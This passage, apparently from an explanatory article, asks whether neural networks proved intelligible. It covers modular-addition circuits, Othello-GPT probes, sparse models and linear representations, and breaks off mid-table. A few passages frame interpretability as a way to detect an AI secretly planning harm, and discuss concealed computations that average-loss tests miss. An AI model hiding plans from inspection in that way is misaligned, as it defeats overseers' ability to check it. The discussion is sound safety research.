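# Whether the internals of neural networks turned out intelligible to humans

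## What was expected of neural networks, and what it means to understand one

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. Engineers choose the network's shape and its data, but a training procedure sets the weights, starting from random values and repeatedly adjusting them to improve the network's scores on some task. The trained network may translate Finnish or write working software, but its makers cannot tell from the weights how it does so. Interpretability researchers try to find out. Those working on "mechanistic" interpretability try to recover the actual steps of the computation, roughly as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program.

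People who worried about advanced AI wanted to understand neural networks so that they could inspect a system for dangerous plans before anyone ran it. Many of them expected this to fail, partly because the numbers inside a network were unreadable and partly because they doubted that those numbers represented anything human-like. A smaller group, which had spent years looking inside image classifiers, expected that patient study would make networks understandable. Both groups wrote down their expectations before most of the evidence came in, so we can check them against it.

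### The parts of a transformer

Most of that evidence comes from transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the description of transformers that researchers now commonly use.

A transformer receives text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Each token position carries its vector, called the residual stream, through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights, computes a result from the product, and adds that result back to the stream. Layers change the stream only by adding to it, so at any depth it equals the embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added.

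The layers alternate between two types. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which run in parallel and are the only parts that move information from one position to another. If xⱼ is the residual stream at position j, a head adds to position i the vector

hᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

The numbers Aᵢⱼ, which sum to one for each i, determine where the information comes from. The matrices W_V and W_O determine what the head reads there and how it writes the result. The other type of layer, the MLP (for "multilayer perceptron"), processes each position separately and consists of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple nonlinear function (in many networks max(0, x)), and outputs a single number. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

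Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations, the values that neurons and streams take, change with every input. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores become probabilities for the next token. The training loss is the average of −log p over a large amount of text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Researchers also use this loss to test their account of some part of the model, by replacing that part with their account and measuring how much the loss rises.

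A transformer with all its layers removed is easy to read. Elhage and colleagues show that its embedding and unembedding multiply out to one table of which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The layers make a transformer harder to read, and so does a property of the residual stream. Rotating the stream, along with every matrix that touches it, would leave the model's output unchanged, so there is no particular reason to expect the stream's individual coordinates to mean anything. There is somewhat more reason to expect individual neurons to be meaningful, since each applies its nonlinear function to its own total input.

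A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that the network represents, such as the text being in French. Researchers usually treat a feature as a direction in activation space, meaning a particular mixture of neurons or coordinates, and measure its strength by how far the activations extend in that direction. A single neuron is the simplest such direction. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation.

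To learn what part of a network does, researchers interfere with it. They switch it off (ablation), add a direction to the activations and watch how the model's behaviour shifts (steering), or copy activations from one run into another (patching). *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a joint review of the field, illustrates patching with two prompts, "the capital of Italy is" and "the capital of France is". If copying a part's activations from the Italian run into the French one changes the answer from Paris to Rome, that part affects which capital the model names. Researchers learn nothing from this test about what the two prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

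### Opaque matrices, alien contents

The best-known statement of the pessimistic expectation is *AGI Ruin*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote in June 2022. MIRI is a nonprofit that worked on AI risk long before the subject was widely taken seriously. *AGI Ruin* is a numbered list of reasons to think that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would kill everyone. Two entries make different claims about what goes on inside a network.

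In entry 25, Yudkowsky writes that nobody has any idea what is happening inside the "giant inscrutable matrices", and that graphs of where a transformer directs its attention do not help someone who needs to know whether it was planning to kill people. In entry 33, he argues that an AI does not build its thoughts from the concepts people use, and that its contents are "very likely, incredibly alien". On this view, even if researchers learned to read the matrices, what they found would not translate well into human thinking.

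Yudkowsky asserts entry 33 more than he argues for it, though other entries give it some support. He says text is a poor record of the thinking that produced it, because words capture only the surface of human thought. He also cites AlphaZero, a DeepMind game-playing program that surpassed human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself, without learning from human games. In another entry, which counts slightly against entry 33, he says training pushes capable systems towards much the same beliefs about their environment, since wrong beliefs produce wrong predictions. Two minds can still agree on the facts but organize them with different concepts. Taking the argument a step further leads to the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is that very different learners settle on the same concepts.

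He was mainly concerned with systems that did not yet exist. He wrote in entry 26 that even if people discovered that a medium-strength system was planning murder, they would still not know how to build a stronger one that wasn't. In a September 2021 chat, which MIRI published, he predicted a "completely inscrutable model" at the point where making it more powerful would be lethal. He also expected AGI to look more like MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to plan by playing games, than like the language model GPT-3. Findings about language models therefore apply to his main concern only by extrapolation. Researchers can test the alien claim on language models, however, because entry 33 names GPT-3 and they can examine the internals of such models.

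*AGI Ruin* also denies that building a safe superintelligence is impossible in principle. Yudkowsky thinks people could probably do it in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. So his complaint about opacity is a forecast of what people will know by the time they need it, and it could be correct even if people get slowly and steadily better at reading networks.

### The case for expecting readable networks

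Chris Olah led an interpretability team at OpenAI when Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, reported on thousands of hours spent with the neurons of InceptionV1, an image classifier. They had expected a mess. What they found led them to three claims, which they labelled speculative:

1. Features are the basic units of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and people can study and understand them rigorously.
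2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand rigorously.
3. Analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. This is the claim of universality.

Their main example is a family of neurons in an early layer that respond to curved edges, each at a different orientation. A few pictures could mislead, so the team tested in seven ways whether these neurons detect curves. They generated images from scratch to excite a neuron as much as possible, and got curves. They looked at the photographs that excited it most. They also drew artificial curves at various angles, and they rotated photographs and saw one neuron stop responding as the neuron for the next orientation started.

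The other three tests used the weights. The first found a pattern that people could read in the connections into each neuron, with positive weights from earlier detectors of similar orientation arranged along an arc, and negative weights from detectors of the opposite orientation. The second found that the later neurons that drew on the curve detectors responded to circles, spirals and similar shapes. In the third, the team set all the weights by hand to follow the same pattern, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the learned ones. Many smaller weights still had no role that anyone could name, and the tests could not rule out that the neurons also responded, in rare cases, to something else.

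Larger structures looked readable too. A car detector deeper in the network draws on windows at the top of its field and wheels at the bottom. But some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things (cat faces and the fronts of cars, in one case), which Olah and colleagues called a major challenge. They had only anecdotal evidence for universality, from a couple of low-level features that recurred in several vision models. They compared their three claims with those of Theodor Schwann, a founder of cell theory, who was badly wrong about his third.

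A more ambitious version was already circulating. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger (2019) described Olah's hope of turning a network into code that people can understand, a kind of reverse compilation. The code might be as large as the Linux kernel, but it would be faithful to the network, and people would produce it by working through the network, neuron by neuron if necessary. Olah called the account pretty accurate in the comments on Hubinger's post.

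Hubinger also reported Olah's forecast of how intelligibility would change with scale. Very simple models, such as a linear regression, are easy to understand. Somewhat larger ones are muddled because they lack the capacity to form the concepts they need and use confused substitutes. Beyond that, Olah expected concepts to become crisper as models improved, up to about human-level performance, and then to stay crisp but become "quite alien". So the optimist and the pessimist agreed about systems far beyond human ability but disagreed about all those below that level.

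The evidence for this curve was thin. Hubinger's example is that InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older classifier. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the post in the comments a year later, was unpersuaded. He wrote that classifiers may appear to use nearly human concepts, but that it is hard to reason confidently about those concepts when nobody knows how the network constructs them. He also didn't expect manual inspection of every neuron and weight to scale.

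By 2023 "giant inscrutable matrices" had become a stock phrase on LessWrong, the forum where much of this argument took place. In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023) objected to the implication that some other design would be easier to read. Every known generally intelligent system consists of vast numbers of simple connected units, and 1a3orn argued that trained matrices are the most convenient of these systems to study. Biological neurons fire asynchronously, and in analogue hardware just reading a connection's strength could take a lot of work, whereas a matrix is a file that one can copy and inspect at leisure. On this view, a language model is hard to interpret because of its subject matter, which is everything people have written about, and any other model that predicted text equally well would be about as hard to interpret.

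This last step is plausible, but nobody can check it until a rival design predicts text that well. The argument is also purely comparative, and as 1a3orn concedes, the lack of a better alternative does not make matrices any easier to interpret.

### Alien without opaque, opaque without alien

One half of Yudkowsky's expectation can hold without the other. *Zoom In* describes neurons that respond when one side of their field holds fine, busy texture and the other side holds smooth, blurry texture. Olah and colleagues had not anticipated these neurons and were at first confused by them. The contrast in texture is a sensible clue to where an object ends, especially when the background is out of focus. People did not already have this concept, so it is alien in a small way, but one sentence is enough to explain it.

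The human brain is the reverse case. Its concepts are familiar, but, as Filan pointed out, neuroscientists struggle to recover them from wiring and chemistry. Sharkey and colleagues argue in a footnote that language models would remain hard to understand even if they wrote text by the same processes as people, since nobody has a mechanistic account of how people write. So even when a network contains a familiar concept, people may not be able to find it.

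The distinction between strange concepts and unreadable ones blurs when concepts are so far from human ones that understanding them takes too much effort in practice. When a commenter asked Olah about AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, he speculated that it must use abstractions human players lack. He hoped that people could still grasp them with effort, but he expected the effort to grow as abstractions moved further from human ones.

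### Three standards of understanding

Whether a network turned out intelligible also depends on what counts as understanding it. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as being able to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it. Results in the field usually fall short of that but still show partial understanding, and it helps to ask which of three narrower standards they meet.

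The weakest standard is readable content, which requires only that researchers can say what a part represents in words that fit the inputs on which it is active. This standard is easy to meet by accident. Sharkey and colleagues note that people can often find a plausible label for an arbitrarily chosen direction, and that annotators studying directions in BERT, a language model from 2018, read dramatically different meanings into them depending on which dataset supplied the examples. People who look for familiar concepts tend to find some, so finding them is weak evidence that a network's concepts are not alien. *Zoom In* predicts that most neurons, or failing that most of the right directions, can be given a good label. Entry 33 of *AGI Ruin* predicts that most cannot, or that the labels will be human interpretations of something else.

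Causal explanation can expose such a gloss because it requires that changing a part have the effect its label predicts. If a direction stands for French text, ablating it should make the model worse at French and little else, and steering with it should push the output towards French. Olah and colleagues committed themselves to this standard when they wrote that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will do. If entry 33 is right, human labels should be poor guides to such edits. Entry 25 implies less here, since someone can steer a model with a direction while knowing little about how the model uses it. An intervention can also put a network into states that never occurred in training, so an odd result may reflect the intervention more than the part.

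The third standard is coverage, the share of the computation that a description accounts for. Hubinger's version of Olah's hope requires nearly complete coverage. When a commenter asked what "faithful" meant, Gabriel Goh, a member of Olah's team, proposed as a working definition an interpretable network that could replace the original with no loss of final accuracy, and said the team had no interest in approximations. Coverage is not useful without readability, because a dictionary with a separate entry for every input would reproduce a network's activations without explaining them. Average loss is also an imprecise measure of coverage, because a computation that matters on only one input in a million hardly changes the average, and a concealed plan might be such a computation.

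This is why partial success affects the two pessimistic claims so differently. One readable feature that passes the causal test could be enough to show that a system is planning something, but showing that it is not requires accounting for nearly everything the system computes. Researchers could therefore label thousands of features correctly, which would count heavily against entry 33, and still leave the question in entry 25 unanswered. Yudkowsky's remark in the 2021 chat that Olah would get "far too little done far too late" amounts to a forecast that coverage will grow more slowly than capability. Olah's own expectation also depends on coverage. Explaining nine tenths of a network's computation would support much of what *Zoom In* says about features, but if nobody could decipher the rest, the hope of reverse compilation would still fail.

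## Small networks whose learned algorithms were worked out in full

Researchers can check an explanation of a network against the truth by choosing a simple task they already know how to solve, running the network on every possible input, and comparing its internals with textbook methods. The best-studied task of this kind is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face, so four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock.

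In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons to add two numbers modulo 113, that is, to give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. Each number was represented by an arbitrary token, so the input did not show that 5 comes after 4. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon memorised the training pairs but failed on the others. Its accuracy on unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a late jump that researchers call grokking.

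### Adding by rotation

Nanda and colleagues found that the network puts the numbers on circles and adds them by turning. It does this in four steps:

1. The embedding table turns each number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k, the frequency, sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wind around the circle. The network uses five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and so has five circles.
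2. The attention and MLP layers combine the two inputs into cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb). These are the coordinates of the point reached by turning through a's angle and then through b's.
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).
4. The network adds up these cosines over the five frequencies, and the answer with the highest total wins.

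A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. That happens when a+b−c is a multiple of 113, which is exactly when c is the right answer.

A smaller case is easy to do by hand. Take addition modulo 7 with one frequency, k = 1, so that w = 2π/7, or about 51 degrees. To add 3 and 5, start from their points on the circle, (−0.90, 0.43) and (−0.22, −0.97). Step 2 gives

cos(8w) = (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) ≈ 0.62

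sin(8w) = (0.43)(−0.22) + (−0.90)(−0.97) ≈ 0.78

This is also the point for the number 1, because 8 and 1 are a full turn apart. The score for each answer c is then 0.62 cos(wc) + 0.78 sin(wc):

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

The score is highest for the answer 1, the remainder when 8 is divided by 7. With 113 numbers on the circle, a single frequency would barely separate the right answer, which would score 1, from the nearest wrong answers, which would score 0.998. Extra frequencies help because numbers that are neighbours on one circle are far apart on others. If all five frequencies counted equally, the right answer would total 5, and an answer off by one would total about −2.

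### Testing the account

A formula can fit a network's outputs without describing how the network produces them, so Nanda and colleagues also examined the network's weights and neuron activations. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, account for almost all of the weights from the neurons to the answer scores. Along those directions, the functions in step 2 explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the neurons' activations. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula that uses a single frequency.

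The team then ran ablations, in which removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss sharply. Removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%, so the rest was apparently noise. Replacing the 433 neurons with their formulas raised the loss by 3% and left the accuracy unchanged. Deleting only the ten directions from the neurons' activations raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than guessing at random among 113 answers.

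The explanation also showed why the network's accuracy on unseen pairs jumped suddenly during training. By tracking the five frequencies, the team saw the rotation circuit form between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while the network still did badly on unseen pairs. The jump came afterwards, as a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers. From the test scores alone, the network would have seemed to learn addition at the jump.

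The field's standard example of a fully worked-out network was at first only partly explained. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues showed that the MLP's output fits the formula but did not explain how its neurons produce it.

### A second algorithm for the same sums

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar networks can learn different methods for the same task. They trained networks on addition modulo 59. A standard one-layer transformer learned the rotation method, which they called the Clock. A nearly identical network, with its attention fixed to weigh both numbers equally, learned a different method, which they called the Pizza.

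The Pizza also starts with points on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between the two inputs. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on, rather like finding which slice a piece of pepperoni is on. The Clock has to multiply its inputs together, whereas the Pizza needs only absolute values, which are easy to build from neurons that compute max(0, x). The Pizza's score for answer c is

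|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The first factor is the same for every c, so it does not change which answer scores highest. But it shrinks all the scores when the two inputs are nearly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre. In the modulo 7 example, the Pizza gives the right answer a score of 0.62 for 3+5 but only 0.22 for 6+2, although both sums leave remainder 1. The Clock gives it a score of 1 in both cases.

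Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the two apart. When they isolated single circles in the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%. With only one circle left, the network's accuracy fell to 33%, and it failed completely at particular distances between the inputs, as the Pizza formula predicts. The intact network avoids these failures by using several circles that fail at different distances.

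The team varied the strength of attention between the two designs and found a fairly sharp boundary, with networks learning Pizzas when attention was weak and Clocks when it was strong. But many of the networks learned neither. By a strict standard, only 34% of the one-layer networks that solved the task arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Others arranged the numbers along lines or looping curves, which the team left for later work. Nanda and colleagues had found broadly the same algorithm when they varied the depth, the modulus and the amount of data, so how universal a mechanism looks depends heavily on the range of designs researchers try.

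The difference between the Clock and the Pizza also depends on the level of detail. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats both as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which can identify a number from its remainders under several divisors. In both kinds of network, a group of neurons responds to numbers spaced at roughly even intervals, such as every fourth one. Each group therefore narrows the answer to a few candidates, and only one candidate fits all the groups. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found similar periodic features in a quite different design, an image generator that had learned modular addition from pictures. So one abstract method may well underlie many networks, but explaining why a particular network gives a less confident answer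 to 6+2 than to 3+5 still requires the details.

### Trigonometry in language models

These networks did only modular addition. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for the same mathematics in three language models that had learned arithmetic from general text: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which have six to eight billion parameters. They gave the models every addition problem that pairs two whole numbers from 0 to 99.

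In all three models, the activations for a number lie roughly on what the researchers call a helix. One direction records the number's size, and four circles record its position in cycles of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The cycle of 10 gives the last digit, and the cycle of 2 shows whether the number is even. To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, the researchers ran it on one sum and replaced its activations for a number with a reconstruction, built only from the helix, of the activations for a number in another sum. At the best layer, this raised the score of the other sum's answer by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the real activations and 6.1 for a standard statistical compression of the same size. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

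They then followed the computation through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. But like Nanda and colleagues, they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices into one.

The fit was weaker for Llama3.1-8B. For dividing, multiplying by 1.5 and solving a simple equation, the statistical compression worked better than the helix, so the models probably store something else about numbers too. Kantamneni and Tegmark also cite a rival account by Nikankin and colleagues, who studied the same three models and concluded that they do arithmetic with rules of thumb, each carried out by particular neurons, rather than with one algorithm. The two accounts may be compatible, because the helix describes what the models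 represent, and nobody has shown that the missing step is a clean trigonometric identity rather than many neurons that each handle some of the cases.

### A board game in the wrong vocabulary

Researchers could guess what a network trained on addition might represent. Interpreting a network is harder when they have the right facts in mind but describe them in the wrong terms. A network trained on the board game Othello became the standard example of this problem.

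In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any enemy discs caught between their own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves. It saw only sequences made from 60 different move tokens, without the board or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To rule out memorisation, the team trained another copy after excluding all games with one particular opening move, a quarter of all possible games. That copy's top choice was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

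The team then tested whether the network keeps track of the board. They trained probes, small classifiers that predict from the network's activations whether a square is black, white or empty. A linear probe can only weight the activations and add them up, so it works well only if each fact has its own direction in the activations. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the roughly 27% they got wrong on an untrained network. A probe with a hidden layer got as few as 1.7% wrong. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form. They also showed that the network uses this representation. When they changed the activations until the probe's output matched a different board, the network chose moves that were legal on that board.

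In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used a linear probe on the same network to predict whether a disc belonged to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent. The probe, which used the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", was right up to 99.6% of the time, while in their tests a linear probe for black and white reached only 75%.

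Because the players alternate, a black disc is "mine" on odd-numbered moves and "yours" on even-numbered ones. The direction for "mine" therefore means black half the time and white the other half, so no fixed weighting of the activations can recover the colour. The more powerful probe could recover it because it had enough capacity to compute whose turn it was and convert "mine" and "yours" into black and white. Coding the board as "mine" and "yours" is also more efficient, since the rules for a legal move are the same for both players.

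Describing squares as "mine" or "yours" also made the network easier to control. Li and colleagues had needed a step-by-step search to edit the network's internal board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg just added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream. The network's predictions then contained an average of 0.10 errors about which moves were legal on the altered board, compared with 2.72 when they left the activations alone.

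The network was the same in both papers. Its code had looked complicated but turned out to be a simple one for a concept that every board-game player has. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network's concepts are alien, because the researchers may have looked for the right information in the wrong form. This counts somewhat against the pessimists' expectation about alien concepts, but it is less reassuring about opacity. The people who guessed correctly knew the game and could check every square, and nobody has a similar list of everything a large language model might represent.

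Later work on Othello also distinguished information that can be read from a network from information that the network uses. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reported that a one-layer model represents the board linearly but does not use that representation to choose moves, whereas a four-layer model does. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that late in the game, the original network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board. They suspect that it relies on simpler shortcuts when few squares are empty, so the board representation, though real, does not explain everything the network does. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the Othello experiment with larger architectures, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and reported more direct evidence that such models learn the board.

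### Understanding as a shorter proof

Researchers who test an explanation with probes and ablations have to decide how good it must be to count as adequate. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed a stricter test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Someone who understands a small network should be able to prove how accurate it is with much less work than proving it by running the network on every input.

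They trained 151 one-layer transformers, without MLPs, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. All of them learned the same simple method. The attention head attends mostly to the largest number, with each step up in size multiplying the attention by about 3.4, and copies that number to the output. The team then wrote proofs that relied on this explanation to different degrees. Each proof guarantees a minimum accuracy:

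| Type of proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use some of the explanation | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use most of the explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

Partial understanding cut the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million and lowered the accuracy it guaranteed by less than five percentage points. Relying more heavily on the explanation lowered the guarantee much further, because the explanation ignores small leftover terms in the weights. A proof has to cover the worst case for anything it does not explain, and in the worst case many small errors add up and grow as they pass from one matrix to the next. The errors do not add up this way in the real networks, but Gross and colleagues had no short argument for why not. They suspect that often no such argument exists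 in a form people could follow.

"Attend to the largest number and copy it" is a correct description that passes the usual causal tests, but a proof based mostly on it guarantees only 70% accuracy for a network that is right 99.9% of the time. Ablation would not have exposed this gap, because it shows what happens when the unexplained parts behave typically. Worst-case proof may be too strict a standard for everyday use, but ruling out a rare and dangerous behaviour would require something close to it.

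### Networks trained to be readable

If leftover connections spoil an explanation, one remedy is to train networks with few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with transformers that predict Python code. After every training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, until only about one weight in a thousand was left in the sparsest models. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few places.

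The team wrote 20 small tasks, such as deciding whether quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it with every other part of the model frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary "dense" models with the same training loss. Switching off only the circuit badly damaged performance, so the model needed those parts.

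The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model predicts next.

Another circuit determines whether a list of numbers needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the text so far, so a higher average means deeper nesting. The team predicted from this mechanism alone that the model would close too few brackets in a long list, which dilutes the average, and too many after a stray opening bracket in an earlier comment. Both kinds of input caused the predicted errors in the full model, and the long lists also caused errors in dense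 models of similar ability. Correctly predicting mistakes on new inputs is strong evidence of understanding by the standard of Sharkey and colleagues.

For the same ability, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense ones. Making a model of fixed size sparser makes it easier to interpret but worse at predicting code. Larger sparse models improve on both counts, but the team has not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The three circuits the team interpreted by hand came from tasks chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day of work. One of the researchers acknowledges in an essay, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, that neurons picked at random from these models are generally much less interpretable than those in the chosen circuits. Results for individual weights are somewhat better. *Individual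 Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models.

Nobody will run a commercial system on sparse models, so the method matters mainly if it reveals something about dense ones. Gao and colleagues began to test this by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, along with maps that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to write the other type. A second test, on a different task, had a weaker effect.

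### From toy networks to large ones

The toy results count against the idea that trained matrices are inherently unreadable. Ordinary training produced methods that people could write down and test, and in some cases use to predict errors. People could understand these methods once they found them, even though hardly anyone would have guessed that a network adds by rotation. At least one lesson carried over to models trained on ordinary text, where Kantamneni and Tegmark knew to look for circles because of the work on modular addition.

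But researchers chose these tasks because they have short solutions, and much of what a language model does has no known short solution. It has to store a vast number of facts about people, places and words, and there is no reason to expect that a few lines of trigonometry could express them. A large model may also use several methods for the same task, as Othello-GPT seems to. So success on small networks is weak evidence about how much of a large model people could explain.

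Failure on a small network is more informative than success, because a method that cannot handle a tiny network is unlikely to explain a huge one completely. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, published examples of such failures in January 2026. Its *AlgZoo* contains networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. By ARC's demanding standard, an explanation should let someone work out a network's accuracy from its weights at least as efficiently as by testing it on random inputs. The largest network that ARC thinks it more or less understands has 32 parameters. The next one it studied closely has 16 neurons and 432 parameters, while GPT-J has about 14 million times as many parameters. ARC could describe five of the 16 neurons well, as tracking the largest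 number so far with one input or another left out, but most of the other eleven have too many connections to separate in this way.

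## Concepts stored as directions inside language models

Nobody has explained a large language model neuron by neuron, so researchers have mostly looked for individual concepts in a model's activations and tested whether the model uses them. Most of them rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network encodes concepts as directions in activation space. If this is right, researchers could find out whether a model treats a sentence as true by computing one weighted sum of an activation's thousands of coordinates, without decoding each one.

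The idea is older than transformers. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that, in the word vectors learned by small language models, the step from "man" to "woman" was roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", so adding it to "king" gave a vector close to "queen". The pattern was inconsistent. Lee, Canby and colleagues recount in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, completed 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one. They also counted 11 new papers that used the hypothesis's name in 2023 and 447 in 2025, and they complain that the name often has different meanings in different papers.

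### Reading, steering and summing

At least three claims are called the linear representation hypothesis. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) explains how they differ. Let h be the vector of activations at some layer.

1. People can read the concept with a linear probe. For some fixed vector w and number b, w·h + b gives the concept's value on each input.
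2. People can change the concept by adding a vector. For some fixed vector v, replacing h with h + αv makes the model behave as if the concept were stronger, and a larger α has a larger effect.
3. The activations as a whole are a sum of such vectors, h ≈ b + Σᵢ xᵢvᵢ, where vᵢ is the direction for concept i and xᵢ is its strength on this input.

These claims roughly match the three standards of understanding. A probe shows that content is readable, steering tests whether that content has the effects expected from its label, and writing an activation as a sum of concept directions with nothing left over would give full coverage. Researchers also distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis, that some concepts are linear, from a strong version, that all are.

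People cannot always steer a concept that they can read. The model may hold information that its later layers do not use, as was the case with the board in the one-layer Othello model. Even when the model uses the information, the best vector for reading it can differ from the best vector for changing it. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and stores truth, t, along (1, 0) and some other property, f, along (1, 1). Its activations are then (t + f, f). To read t regardless of f, a probe has to subtract the second coordinate from the first, so w = (1, −1). To raise t by one without changing f, an experimenter would add v = (1, 0). Adding the probe's vector instead would raise t by two and lower f by one, and the change in f might affect the model's answer more than the change in t.

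Yao and colleagues make the same point in general terms. A computer stores steering vectors and probes as lists of numbers, but they are different kinds of object because they change differently when the activations are described in new coordinates. If the activations h become Ah, the steering vector v becomes Av, while the probe w becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀw.

Successful steering is weak evidence that h is entirely a sum of concept vectors. Even if researchers found a hundred vectors that each change one concept, the rest of h might still hold information in some other form.

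Park and colleagues proved in 2024 that the directions for reading and steering a concept correspond under certain conditions. They defined a measure of angle under which concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's gender and its language, lie at right angles. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) explains that this result is appealing for steering because pushing along one direction would leave the others unchanged. But the proof covers only the last layer, just before the unembedding, and only concepts defined by pairs of words such as "king" and "queen". Lee and colleagues point out that experiments usually find the clearest directions in the middle layers, and that nobody has explained why.

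### Reading place and time

To train a probe, researchers run the model on many inputs whose labels they know, save the activations at one layer, and find the weights that best turn activations into labels. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, did this for Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta. One of their datasets contained the names of 39,585 places around the world with their latitudes and longitudes. If each row of the matrix A holds the activations for one place name, and each row of Y its coordinates, the probe is the matrix W that minimises

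‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term penalises wrong coordinates and the second penalises large weights. The researchers then tested the probe on places left out of its training. They repeated this with places in the United States and New York City, and with three sets of dates. The table gives the share of the variation that the probes explained in the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

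| What the probe predicts | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Location of places in the United States | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Location of places in New York City | 0.36 | 0.31 |
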